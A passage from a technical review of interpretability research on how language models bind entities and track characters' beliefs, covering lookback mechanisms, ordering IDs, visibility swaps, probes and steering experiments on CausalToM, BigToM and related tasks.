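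Interpreting the IDs requires a further inference. In CausalToM, the first character always handles the first object and the first drink, so "first character", "first object" and "first drink" could all be one code for "first event". If so, the swaps described above would still give the same results. In the question about Bob and the cup, "Bob" would carry the code for the first event and "cup" the code for the second, and the mismatch would lead to "unknown". With only two events, the codes might even mean "earlier" and "latest". A story in which Bob fills both the bottle and the cup would help to separate these possibilities, because Bob would be the first character but the cup would be the second object.

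Swaps also don't show that the model has no other route to the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this for their list-searching heads by blocking the heads' access to the list. On questions the model had answered correctly, disabling 79 heads, under 2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. A similar test for the answer lookback would stop heads between layers 52 and 56 from attending from the colon to the drinks. If the model still answered "beer", it would have to be getting the word another way.

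### Two more models

Prakash and colleagues repeated the CausalToM experiments, using the same pairs of stories, on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is nearly six times as large as the original model, and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model from another developer. They found the same pattern of results in both models, including the result that is hardest to explain without a pointer, in which the model answers with a drink that is right for neither prompt.

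The replication makes it unlikely that lookbacks are a quirk of one model's training. In independent work on false-belief stories, Sahin and colleagues also found that a separate group of heads in the later layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct retrieves the answer word, which fits an answer lookback. But the evidence for small subspaces comes only from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The replication also used the same stories, so it did not test whether lookbacks occur with other kinds of text.

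### The evidence from BigToM

Unlike CausalToM, BigToM includes false beliefs, but its stories are hard to alter. Prakash and colleagues could therefore repeat only some of their experiments on it, all in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and they call the results preliminary.

The clearest result concerns the answer lookback. In the original story, the right answer is the second of two states, "almond milk". In the counterfactual, a completely different story, the right answer is the first state, "thrilling plot". Copying the final token's vector from the counterfactual into the original at a layer between 33 and 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the original story. Copying it after layer 59 produced "thrilling plot". These layers are close to those in CausalToM, where the pointer was at the colon from layer 34 to 52 and the payload after layer 56.

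In one respect this is better evidence than the CausalToM version. CausalToM's sentences follow a fixed pattern, so the first drink always appears in almost the same place, and a pointer to "about the fortieth word of the story" would work nearly as well as a pointer to "the first drink". The two BigToM stories are worded differently, so an exact position in one would be unlikely to lead to the right words in the other.

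In BigToM, however, "first" could mean either the first state mentioned or the state before the change. The text mentions the oat milk first, and the oat milk was in the pitcher before the swap, so Noor believes it is still there if she missed the swap. The experiment can't show which one the pointer represents, because every story tells its events in order.

A second experiment looked for the character's ID in the question. The researchers paired a story with a question about someone from a different story, and the model answered "unknown". They then replaced the vector at that person's name with the vector from the person's own story. When they did this between layers 9 and 28, the model answered with a state from the story it was given. The copied vector evidently carried information that made the model treat the unfamiliar name as the story's own character. That information could be an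 ID for "first character", but many BigToM stories have only one important character, so it could equally be a code for "someone in this story".

The binding lookback has less support in BigToM than the answer lookback. The researchers did not repeat the swaps that located its address and source references, and it isn't obvious what the address would be. In CausalToM, each drink has its own character and container. In BigToM, both states belong to the same thing, such as the pitcher, and some stories have no second person who causes the change. For instance, fog may roll in without a hiker noticing. The IDs of the hiker and the place would be the same for clear weather and for fog, so the model has to use other information to select between them, presumably whether the character noticed the change.

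Even the answer pointer occupies different subspaces in the two datasets, though, as Prakash and colleagues note, it seems to do the same job in both. This weakens the claim that the model has one mechanism for tracking beliefs. The strongest version of that claim is that the same heads read the same code in any story. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the model follows a similar procedure at similar depths on both sets of stories, with codes that may not be interchangeable.

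Some of the difference could come from the method. It computes its list of candidate directions from the model's activations on one set of stories, so two datasets yield two lists. Its mask is also penalized for every direction it keeps, so it may keep only part of a code that the model stores in several places. A more direct test is to move the code itself. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this when they took the query for "is this a fruit?" from a prompt in one language and found that it still worked on a list in another. The equivalent test here would copy the code for "first drink" from a story about Bob and Carla into Noor's story. If the model then answered "oat milk", the two datasets would share a code. If it did not, the model would probably have learned much the same procedure more than once.

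## What happens with more characters and objects

With two characters and two drinks, a code for "first" and "second" is enough to find either drink. It is less obvious that the same method would work for ten. Most of the evidence on this question comes from research on binding, the linking of things in a text that belong together, such as a person and her drink.

### Binding without beliefs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to link him to Thailand and not to France. They proposed that it gives both members of a pair the same tag, a binding ID, by adding a vector for the tag to the vector for the word:

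$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2), \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{Thailand}} = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(2).$$

Here $f$ stands for the word, $b$ for the tag, $E$ for entities (people) and $A$ for attributes (countries). If this is right, addition and subtraction should be enough to swap the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. LLaMA-30B now linked Alice to Thailand and Bob to France, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the people's tags, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

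Tags from one task also worked on another. In passages with three pairs, the model's accuracy on the capitals task was 80% with tags from a task about fruits and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different method instead of binding IDs.

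The lookback study took the term "ordering ID" from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the model's activations along which the values rise with a box's place in the list. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and after two steps, the map.

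After three steps the answer was still "map", and after four it was "string", so the model had skipped "coat", which came between them. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. An ordering ID is therefore more like a position on a continuous scale than a separate label. Feng and Steinhardt had similarly found that their model confused binding IDs that were close together.

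Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the attention heads involved, again with seven boxes. In Llama-7B, 72 heads were enough to match the full model's accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give 14%. The heads pass along the position of the correct box, and the last group uses that position to attend to the object. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 82%, and the same 72 heads alone still reached 72% or 73%.

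These tasks involve boxes, which have no beliefs, and nobody in them sees or misses anything. Ordering codes, and attention heads that use them to fetch a word, are therefore not specific to stories about minds.

### A third character

Swaps are harder to interpret when a story has only two possible answers. If a swap changes the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the copied vector might contain a pointer to the first drink, or it might only bias the model's search away from coffee. Sahin and colleagues raise this problem with their own false-belief experiments and recommend using three or more candidates. With three drinks, a bias against coffee would still leave two possible answers.

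Prakash and colleagues extended CausalToM to three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three of their models succeeded on stories without visibility sentences, but none succeeded consistently on stories with them. A third character makes the visibility questions considerably harder because there are six possible facts about who can observe whom, instead of two.

The researchers therefore repeated the swaps only on stories without visibility sentences, and only in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the smallest of the three models. They again found a binding lookback followed by an answer lookback. A code that could only mean "earlier" or "latest" could not identify the middle drink in these stories. But each character still had one container and one drink, so the model might use a single code for each event.

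### Three ways to point to a word

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested much longer lists, with up to twenty groups of linked words. They describe their subject as the pointers that lookbacks use, and they designed a swap in which three kinds of pointer lead to three different answers:

| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
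| Counterfactual | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the vector at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. The new answer depends on what kind of pointer the vector contains:

| Kind of retrieval | Pointer in the copied vector | Answer after the swap |
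|---|---|---|
| Positional: find the group by its place in the order | second group | jam |
| Lexical: find the group by the word in the question | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: follow a pointer that came from the answer word and leads back to it | pie | pie |

If the swap had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

A model might need reflexive retrieval, though it seems circular, because attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the text, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea" as an address, but the vector at "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, it retrieves this pointer and passes it to the final token, which uses it to find "Tim".

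The model might also have answered "pie" because the copied vector already contained that word. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the counterfactual to cod, which does not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" after a swap at the same layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer, which had no target in a text without cod. By the next layer, the model had replaced the pointer with the word.

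### Where position becomes unreliable

In lists of twenty groups, the positional pointer almost completely determined the answer when it led to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Most other answers came from the lexical and reflexive pointers, or from groups close to the one the positional pointer indicated. The positional pointer seemed to give only an approximate location there, as one would expect if the model encodes order as a point on a continuous scale.

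Results for the middle positions got worse as the list grew from three groups to twenty. Longer lists also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the short lists with filler to make every text the same length. The pattern barely changed, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of words.

They found it on two tasks in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all ten tasks on only two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of the ten, people in a busy restaurant fill containers with drinks, almost as in a CausalToM story, but the questions are about who did what, not beliefs.

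The model compensates for the weak positional pointer mostly with the reflexive pointer if the answer comes first in its group, and mostly with the lexical pointer if it comes last. CausalToM asks about drinks, which come last, so in a longer version the names of the character and the container would probably matter more, and their order less.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three pointers in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

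$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and the $w$ terms are weights learned from the swaps. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get part of the score. The curve's width $\sigma$ varies with the position in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group.

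An example with invented numbers shows why a model would benefit from combining position with the lexical pointer. Suppose position gives three neighbouring groups scores of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. If these are the only candidates, the middle group gets a probability of 45%. If the lexical pointer adds 3 to the middle group's score, its probability rises to 94%.

On a task about musicians, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B's average probabilities after a swap, on a scale where 1 means identical. A pointer to one exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

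That comparison makes position look less useful than it is. An exact pointer does badly on this measure because it puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. When the researchers kept only the positional term but let it spread to neighbouring groups, similarity averaged about 0.76, compared with 0.67 when they kept only the other two terms. Approximate position therefore explains much of the model's behaviour, even in long lists.

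The swaps also create conflicts between pointers that ordinary text does not. In a normal run, all three pointers lead to the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two pointers shared, so an unreliable positional pointer doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

Other researchers have similarly found that position only partly explains how models answer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* reports that position predicted Gemma-2-2B's answers well at the ends of a list but much less well in the middle. The attention heads that Lee and colleagues studied relied on names as well as order.

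In a two-character story, every drink is either first or last, and retrieval by position works best in those two places. The three-character version has only one middle drink. The experiments on CausalToM therefore give no reason to assume that models would track ten characters by order alone. This does not refute lookbacks, because lexical and reflexive retrieval also use a stored reference to find a word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have refined the account of what that reference can be.

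Real stories also have other text between the relevant facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by adding filler sentences between the groups. Gemma-2-2B at first behaved much as before, but as the filler grew, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became less exact. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

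### Several facts about one person

CausalToM stories give one fact about each character, but most stories give more. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used longer texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for these cities formed a grid. One direction corresponded to the person's place in the order and another to the relation's place, so the vector for "Berlin" was at "second person, second relation".

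The team then moved vectors along these directions. Changing the code for the relation made the model favour a different fact about the same person, and changing the code for the person made it favour the same kind of fact about someone else. A single code for "first event" could not produce these effects, because there are several facts about each person. The results suggest that models can keep separate codes for people and relations when a text requires them, but do not show that models do so in CausalToM.

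### When the facts change

Facts also change during a story, as when Anne moves the marble. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of seven boxes followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final token. The probes classified whether an object was in the box named in the question with close to 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. They could not reliably identify which box each object was in, scoring below 30% where guessing would give about 12%.

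Tang and colleagues conclude that the model waits for the question and then gathers the relevant facts, rather than updating a picture of all the boxes as it reads. It handles an added object with a process much like a lookback, but when an object is removed, it marks the object's word so that it becomes a less likely answer, whichever box the question is about. This shortcut is fragile, and the researchers used it to predict new kinds of error, which they then found. Models can learn to do better. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found true state-tracking algorithms in models trained specifically on sequences of swaps (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*).

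Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, reached a similar conclusion about stories in which two boxes swap contents. For example, Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the model is asked what Box R holds after the swap. The four Gemma and Llama models they tested seemed to leave the original links in place. When the models processed the question, they changed the reference for Box R to the one for Box S and used it to fetch "sock" from the original description.

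In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy on this task. One group of them behaved like a pointer. Oh and Demberg copied only this group's attention patterns from a prompt that listed Box S first, which strongly raised the original prompt's score for "rabbit", the object listed first. Copying attention patterns from a prompt with the same order but different objects had almost no effect. This is more direct evidence of a pointer than swapping whole vectors, because it changes where the heads attend without changing the information at those positions. Llama models carried the reference mainly in the keys, while Gemma models carried it in both queries and keys.

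Neither study tested beliefs, but a model that keeps the original links could still find the marble's first location after Anne moves it. It needs that location to predict where Sally will look.

### Beliefs about beliefs

With more characters, a question can also involve more points of view. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions such as what one character thinks another believes about what a third thinks. On questions with four levels of nesting, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shorter question that left off the last character or characters.

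The researchers then hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the model's attention. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the evidence for the full question made its answer at least 160,000 times less likely. When the model had wrongly answered the shorter question instead of the full one, hiding that paragraph had little effect. In those cases, the most important paragraph was usually the one with the evidence for the shorter question, 81% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Qwen.

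These models were evidently retrieving information from the story, but for the wrong point of view. When they only had to record each character's perspective, and an ordinary program worked through the nesting, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. Much of the difficulty was therefore in combining the perspectives. The experiments do not show whether the models used ordering IDs or names to find the paragraphs, but with either kind of pointer they would have to retrieve what the right character knew.

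## How a model uses the statement that one character saw another

Bob can know what is in Carla's cup if he watched her fill it. In one of CausalToM's two settings, the story ends by stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. This changes the correct answer about what Bob believes the cup contains from "unknown" to "coffee". The binding and answer lookbacks find a drink by the character and container paired with it, so they can't produce the new answer alone. Prakash and colleagues propose that a third retrieval, the visibility lookback, supplies the missing information.

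### From "unknown" to "coffee"

The sentences about who can observe whom come after the drinks. Attention runs only backwards, so these sentences can't alter what the model stored at "coffee", where the address still combines the codes for Carla and the cup. They can only affect what happens later, when the model reaches the question. The proposed steps are:

1. At "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model forms a visibility ID, an internal code for whether one character can observe the other.
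2. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address. Another copy travels to the question and the final colon as a pointer.
3. Attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches a payload from the sentence, which is some information about Carla.
4. With that information, the binding lookback can find the coffee's ordering ID, and the answer lookback fetches the word.

Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is Carla's ordering ID, "second character". The earlier invented scores, in which each matching ID adds 3, illustrate how this ID could be enough to favor "coffee". Without it, "beer" and "coffee" tie at 3 for Bob and the cup. If the visibility lookback adds "second character" to the pointer, "coffee" scores 6 and gets about 95% of the weight.

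Carla's ID would have to be added to Bob's rather than replace it. If it replaced Bob's, a question about Bob's own bottle would produce the pointer "second character, first object", which matches neither drink. With both IDs in the pointer, "beer" scores 6 and "coffee" scores 3, so the model still answers correctly.

### Three swaps

The evidence comes from interchange interventions on pairs of stories. In an example from their conference slides, Prakash and colleagues use a story in which Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. Asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model correctly answers "unknown". In the counterfactual story, Carla fills a cup with tea, Bob fills a bottle with water, and Carla can observe Bob. If a swap transfers only the fact that the first character can observe the second, the answer should change to "coffee",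 a word that does not appear in the counterfactual story.

(On the slides, the counterfactual question is about Carla's own cup. That is probably a slip. A swap that included the colon would then carry over a pointer to the first drink, and the model should answer "soda".)

Prakash and colleagues made three kinds of swap in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one layer at a time:

| Tokens whose vectors they replaced | Layers at which the predicted answer appeared |
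|---|---|
| the visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| the question and "Answer:" | after 31 |
| all of these | from 10 onward |

Before layer 10, the vectors at the visibility sentence probably still held the names Carla and Bob, which don't refer to anyone in a story about Karen and Max.

At layer 15, the model has not yet copied the visibility ID to the question. Replacing the sentence's vectors therefore changes the original ID, and the two copies the model makes afterwards match. By layer 35, the payload has already reached the question, so replacing the question's vectors brings in the payload directly, while changing the sentence's vectors comes too late.

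Between layers 24 and 31, neither of these swaps works alone. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model has made both copies of the ID by then but has not yet fetched the payload. A swap at layer 27 would have these effects:

| Swap at layer 27 | Address at the sentence | Pointer at the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cannot observe | cannot observe | unknown |
| Sentence only | can observe | cannot observe | unknown |
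| Question only | cannot observe | can observe | unknown |
| Both | can observe | can observe | coffee |

Replacing only one copy makes it differ from the other, so attention finds no match. Replacing both restores the match. The copies also match when neither is replaced, so a match alone isn't sufficient. The sentence must also hold a useful payload. Prakash and colleagues don't specify what, if anything, the model fetches when the characters cannot observe each other.

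The information must move from the sentence to the question in at least two stages, because there are layers in between where neither swap works. If it moved in a single step, the sentence swap would work until that step and the question swap would work from then on.

It is less certain that the earlier stage delivers a pointer. The question might instead receive half of the information it needs around layer 24 and the other half around layer 31, and add them together. Replacing one group of tokens would then change only half of the information, and both single swaps would fail in the same layers.

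The double swap can't settle this because it should work under either explanation. Information about who can observe whom can only be in the vectors at or after the visibility sentence, so replacing all of those vectors replaces all of it, however the model uses it. The double swap does show that the copied codes work in a new story, since the model answers with Max's coffee instead of Bob's water. To test the match, researchers would need to change only where the heads attend, as Oh and Demberg did with boxes that swap contents.

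The three swaps gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### What the payload might be

Prakash and colleagues could not determine what the payload contains, but they looked for its origin with an attention knockout, which stops attention heads from using chosen parts of the text. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the story sentence about the observed character, to the first visibility sentence, or to both. They then lifted the block one layer at a time and measured how often the visibility swap still gave the predicted answer.

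Each block made the swap less reliable. Prakash and colleagues expected this up to about layer 15, because the visibility sentence names both characters and the model has to collect their ordering IDs there. But accuracy stayed low beyond that layer, especially when they blocked both earlier sentences, so the model was evidently still collecting information it needed at the visibility sentence. They suggest that the model uses another lookback there to fetch the observed character's ordering ID from the story.

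The timing doesn't fit this suggestion very well. If the visibility sentence has both characters' IDs by layer 15, the information it still needs after that is probably not just one of those IDs. It might be information about what the observed character did, but a knockout only shows which sentences the information comes from, not what it is.

Stories with two characters can't settle the question, because Bob has only one person to observe. Suppose that Dan also fills a jug with milk, and that Bob can observe Carla but not Dan:

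| Possible payload | Answer for Bob and Carla's cup | Answer for Bob and Dan's jug |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's ordering ID | coffee | unknown |
| The ordering ID of Carla's drink | coffee | unknown |
| A signal to ignore the character and go by the container | coffee | milk |

The question about Dan's jug would show whether a model only receives a signal to ignore the character. If Carla filled two containers, the test could also distinguish her ID from her drink's ID, because her ID would help the model find both drinks, while a drink's ID would lead only to that drink.

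Prakash and colleagues could not run such tests because their models were unreliable on three-character stories with visibility sentences. Models that rely on a signal to ignore the character would fail on such stories, but so would models that lose track of who can observe whom.

### Seeing the milk change

In CausalToM, seeing gives a character a belief she did not have, while in BigToM it replaces a belief she already held, as when Noor sees her coworker swap the oat milk for almond milk. Prakash and colleagues paired false-belief stories with true-belief ones and copied vectors from each story to the other, predicting that the model's answer would switch to the other state in the original story.

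Swaps at the sentence about whether the character noticed the change worked up to layer 17, swaps at the question worked after layer 26, and swaps at both worked at every layer. As in CausalToM, neither swap worked alone in the layers between, but this gap starts and ends a few layers earlier.

This is the lookback study's most direct evidence about false beliefs, because information about what a character noticed determines whether the model gives the outdated state or the current one. But the proposed payload, the observed character's ordering ID, does not fit these stories. When fog rolls in without a hiker noticing, for example, there is no observed character. The payload would instead have to be information about the event itself or about which of the two states to choose.

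### Inferred beliefs and stated beliefs

A story can also state a belief outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what the character saw. Steele and colleagues compared the two cases by changing only the text. For inferred beliefs, they used their painted-cup stories, in which Carol sees only one of the two painters. Switching which painter Carol sees changed the answer about her belief to the other colour 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B, with 200 cases per model.

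In the tests of stated beliefs, the text already said what colour a character believed the cup to be, and the researchers added a clause about who saw what. Both Qwen models still answered with the stated colour every time, and Mistral did so in 95% of cases. Mentioning that a character saw something evidently does not always change these models' answers.

A model can update a character's stated belief if the character later sees something new. Steele and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 80 items in which someone repaints an object after the text states the character's belief. When the character saw the repainting, the model answered with the new colour 91% of the time. When the character did not see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. If the text repeated the original belief after the visible repainting, the model always answered with the original colour.

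Steele and colleagues attribute the inferred beliefs to a visibility lookback and find that both kinds of belief end up in a shared "value slot" in the activations. But changing the text shows only that the answer depends on what the character saw. The researchers acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that makes the inference.

The ability seems to need a model of a certain size or worked examples in the prompt. Models with about three billion parameters were unreliable or tended to name the last colour mentioned, while models with seven billion answered correctly whichever painter went first. With four worked examples in the prompt, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87% without depending on the order, so it had earlier failed partly because it did not use an ability it already had.

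### From seeing to believing

To predict what Sally believes, a reader has to work out what she could see and then what she would believe as a result. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested these steps separately on eight models. The models correctly identified who perceived each piece of information 78% of the time on ToMi stories and 93% of the time on conversations that people join and leave. Their accuracy was about the same on false-belief and true-belief versions.

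The step from perception to belief was harder. Jung and colleagues gave the models a correct list of who had perceived each sentence, then asked the usual questions about beliefs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the lookback experiments, got 32% of ToMi's false-belief questions right with the list and 80% without it. The list may have confused the model, perhaps because it was in JSON, a notation for structured data. The model scored 98% when the researchers removed everything the character had not perceived, so its trouble was in ignoring that information.

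CausalToM avoids most of this difficulty because its instructions give the rule for inferring belief from perception, and the model never has to ignore a newer fact about the same container. A high score on CausalToM is therefore consistent with the poor result Jung and colleagues found for the same model.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, removed the need for models to infer what a character believed from what she saw. Before each event that a character had missed, they added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that". This substantially improved models' scores on false-belief questions without lowering their scores on true-belief ones. They then prompted models to write such phrases themselves, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BigToM's false-belief questions from 89% to 96.5%. These models are old now, but the result shows how much accuracy depends on whether a text states what a character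 saw or what she knows.

### Reading about visibility and working it out

A visibility sentence states that Bob can observe Carla, so the model doesn't have to infer this from walls, distances, or whether Bob was looking the right way. It does have to read "can observe" as meaning that Bob did observe Carla, and combine that with an earlier sentence about the coffee, which is more than copying a stated belief.

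Ullman's transparent bag story requires more inference from the model, since no sentence states that Sam can see the popcorn. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) divides this reasoning into a physical inference, that one can see into a transparent container, and a more psychological one, that someone who looks at it will recognise what is inside. CausalToM requires neither inference because its visibility sentences state whether one character saw the other.

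Current models can often work out from a scene what someone in it can see. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of numbered blocks on a table. A partition hid the largest block from a person on the far side, called the director. The prompt explained that the director could see a block only if nothing stood in the way. The models, which included several versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, mostly identified correctly which blocks the director could see.

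Guo and colleagues tested whether models use information about what another person can see. In their task, a director asks for the largest block, which should mean the largest one the director can see. When the researchers asked only which block the model would move, five of six GPT models chose the block hidden from the director in at most 7% of replies. When they also asked which blocks the director could see, hidden-block choices rose for all six models, by 12 to 88 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, answered only the version with the extra question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

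Guo and colleagues argue that the extra question led the other models to interpret "largest" as largest from their own viewpoint. When the prompt stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block and wasn't referring to it, fewer than 1% of replies correctly reported what the director could see but made the wrong choice. A wrong action after a correct report therefore doesn't prove that a model can't use another person's perspective.

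Guo and colleagues studied the models' answers and, for two open-weight models, their written reasoning, but not their activations, so their results do not show whether the models used anything like a visibility lookback. A researcher could test this in an open-weight model by replacing "Bob can observe Carla's actions" with a sentence about a glass wall between them, then copying that sentence's vectors into a story where Bob cannot see Carla. If copying them at the same early layers changed the answer to "coffee", the model would probably be forming a similar visibility ID from the layout of the room. If only the explicit sentence's vectors changed the answer, the lookback would depend on the text stating who can see whom.

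## How models keep a character's belief apart from reality

A text can state both what a character believes and what is true, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model reading this has to keep track of both colours, answering "blue" if asked what Anna thinks and "red" if asked what colour the cup is, but it doesn't have to work out what Anna saw. CausalToM can't show how models do this, because its characters never hold false beliefs.

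### Reading a belief from activations

Researchers first looked for characters' beliefs with probes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories from BigToM, such as Noor's, each followed by a statement like "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For each attention head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character would believe it.

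Many heads carried enough information to show whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but they were right more than 80% of the time on a group of heads in the middle layers. If Noor saw the swap, she believes the statement when it is true, and if she didn't, she believes it when it is false. A linear probe that only adds up two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap, can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, so the heads in that group probably contained the combined result.

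Zhu and colleagues also steered the model by pushing the heads' outputs in a chosen direction while it answered. The direction for "Noor believes this" had little effect. The direction for "Noor believes this and it is false" raised accuracy on false-belief items from 33% to 66% but lowered accuracy on true-belief items from 95% to 85%. The model passed both versions of 58% of the stories, up from 31%.

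Steering was less successful in a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. False-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories on which the model passed both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. By subtraction, the share on which it passed only the false-belief version rose from 10% to 36%. Much of the apparent gain came from the model naming the outdated state regardless of what the character had seen.

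In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models with BigToM stories. They could generally decode whether a statement was true from the first layers onward, but could decode what the character believed only from the middle layers. BigToM stories always introduce the true state second, so the early layers might contain only the order of the two states. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on models with further training. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the probes were not simply flexible enough to fit any labels.

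The character's belief also became harder to read after prompt changes that should not have mattered, such as adding ten random tokens to the statement, adding a statement from another story, or spelling out the character's initial belief. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent other people's beliefs, but that these representations are brittle.

Probes can show what information an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it to choose an answer. Steering changes the answer, but it can do so by favouring one option.

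### One value slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues used interventions to find where models separate belief from reality. Their texts state a believed colour and a real one in random order, and the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". The three main models were Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, none of them instruction-tuned. Without worked examples, such models tended to complete the reality sentences with whichever colour came last. After a few worked examples in different wording, the three models completed 90% to 98% of the belief sentences and 97% to 100% of the reality sentences correctly.

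The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions to copy from one run into another. They first applied it at the colour words. If a second text says that Anna believes the cup is green, copying the right directions from "green" into the vector at "blue" should make the model answer that Anna thinks the cup is green.

If models used one code for believed colours and another for real ones, directions learned from belief questions would have little effect on reality questions. The test is how much of their effect transfers:

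$$T = \frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{own}}$ is the share of answers that change to the copied colour on the kind of question used in training, $f_{\text{other}}$ is the share on the other kind, and $f_{\text{random}}$ is the share for random directions. If the three values are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.03, the transfer is 0.87/0.97, or about 90%.

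Directions transferred between belief and reality questions at a rate of 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. In OLMo-2, transfer was 89% from belief questions to reality questions and 85% the other way. The result was similar at five depths in a smaller Qwen model and when the texts described materials instead of colours. These shared directions are the value slot, where stated and inferred beliefs are both stored.

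This is less surprising than the name suggests. The vector at "blue" has to represent that word somehow, and directions that turn one colour word into another should affect any question whose answer depends on the word.

The model also doesn't use the slot to carry a record of Anna's belief forward through the text. In the companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested two smaller models on texts that gave two objects two colours each. At a later mention of one object, probes could read its colours only 7 to 9 percentage points more accurately than the other object's, and the difference vanished after about sixteen sentences of filler. The researchers conclude that a model goes back to the original words when a question calls for them, as in a lookback.

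### A router at the question

Since the slot works the same way for both colours, something else must determine which one the model gives. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last word of the question. They took activations from a donor text about a different object in a different colour, such as a green bowl, and copied a few directions into the question about the cup:

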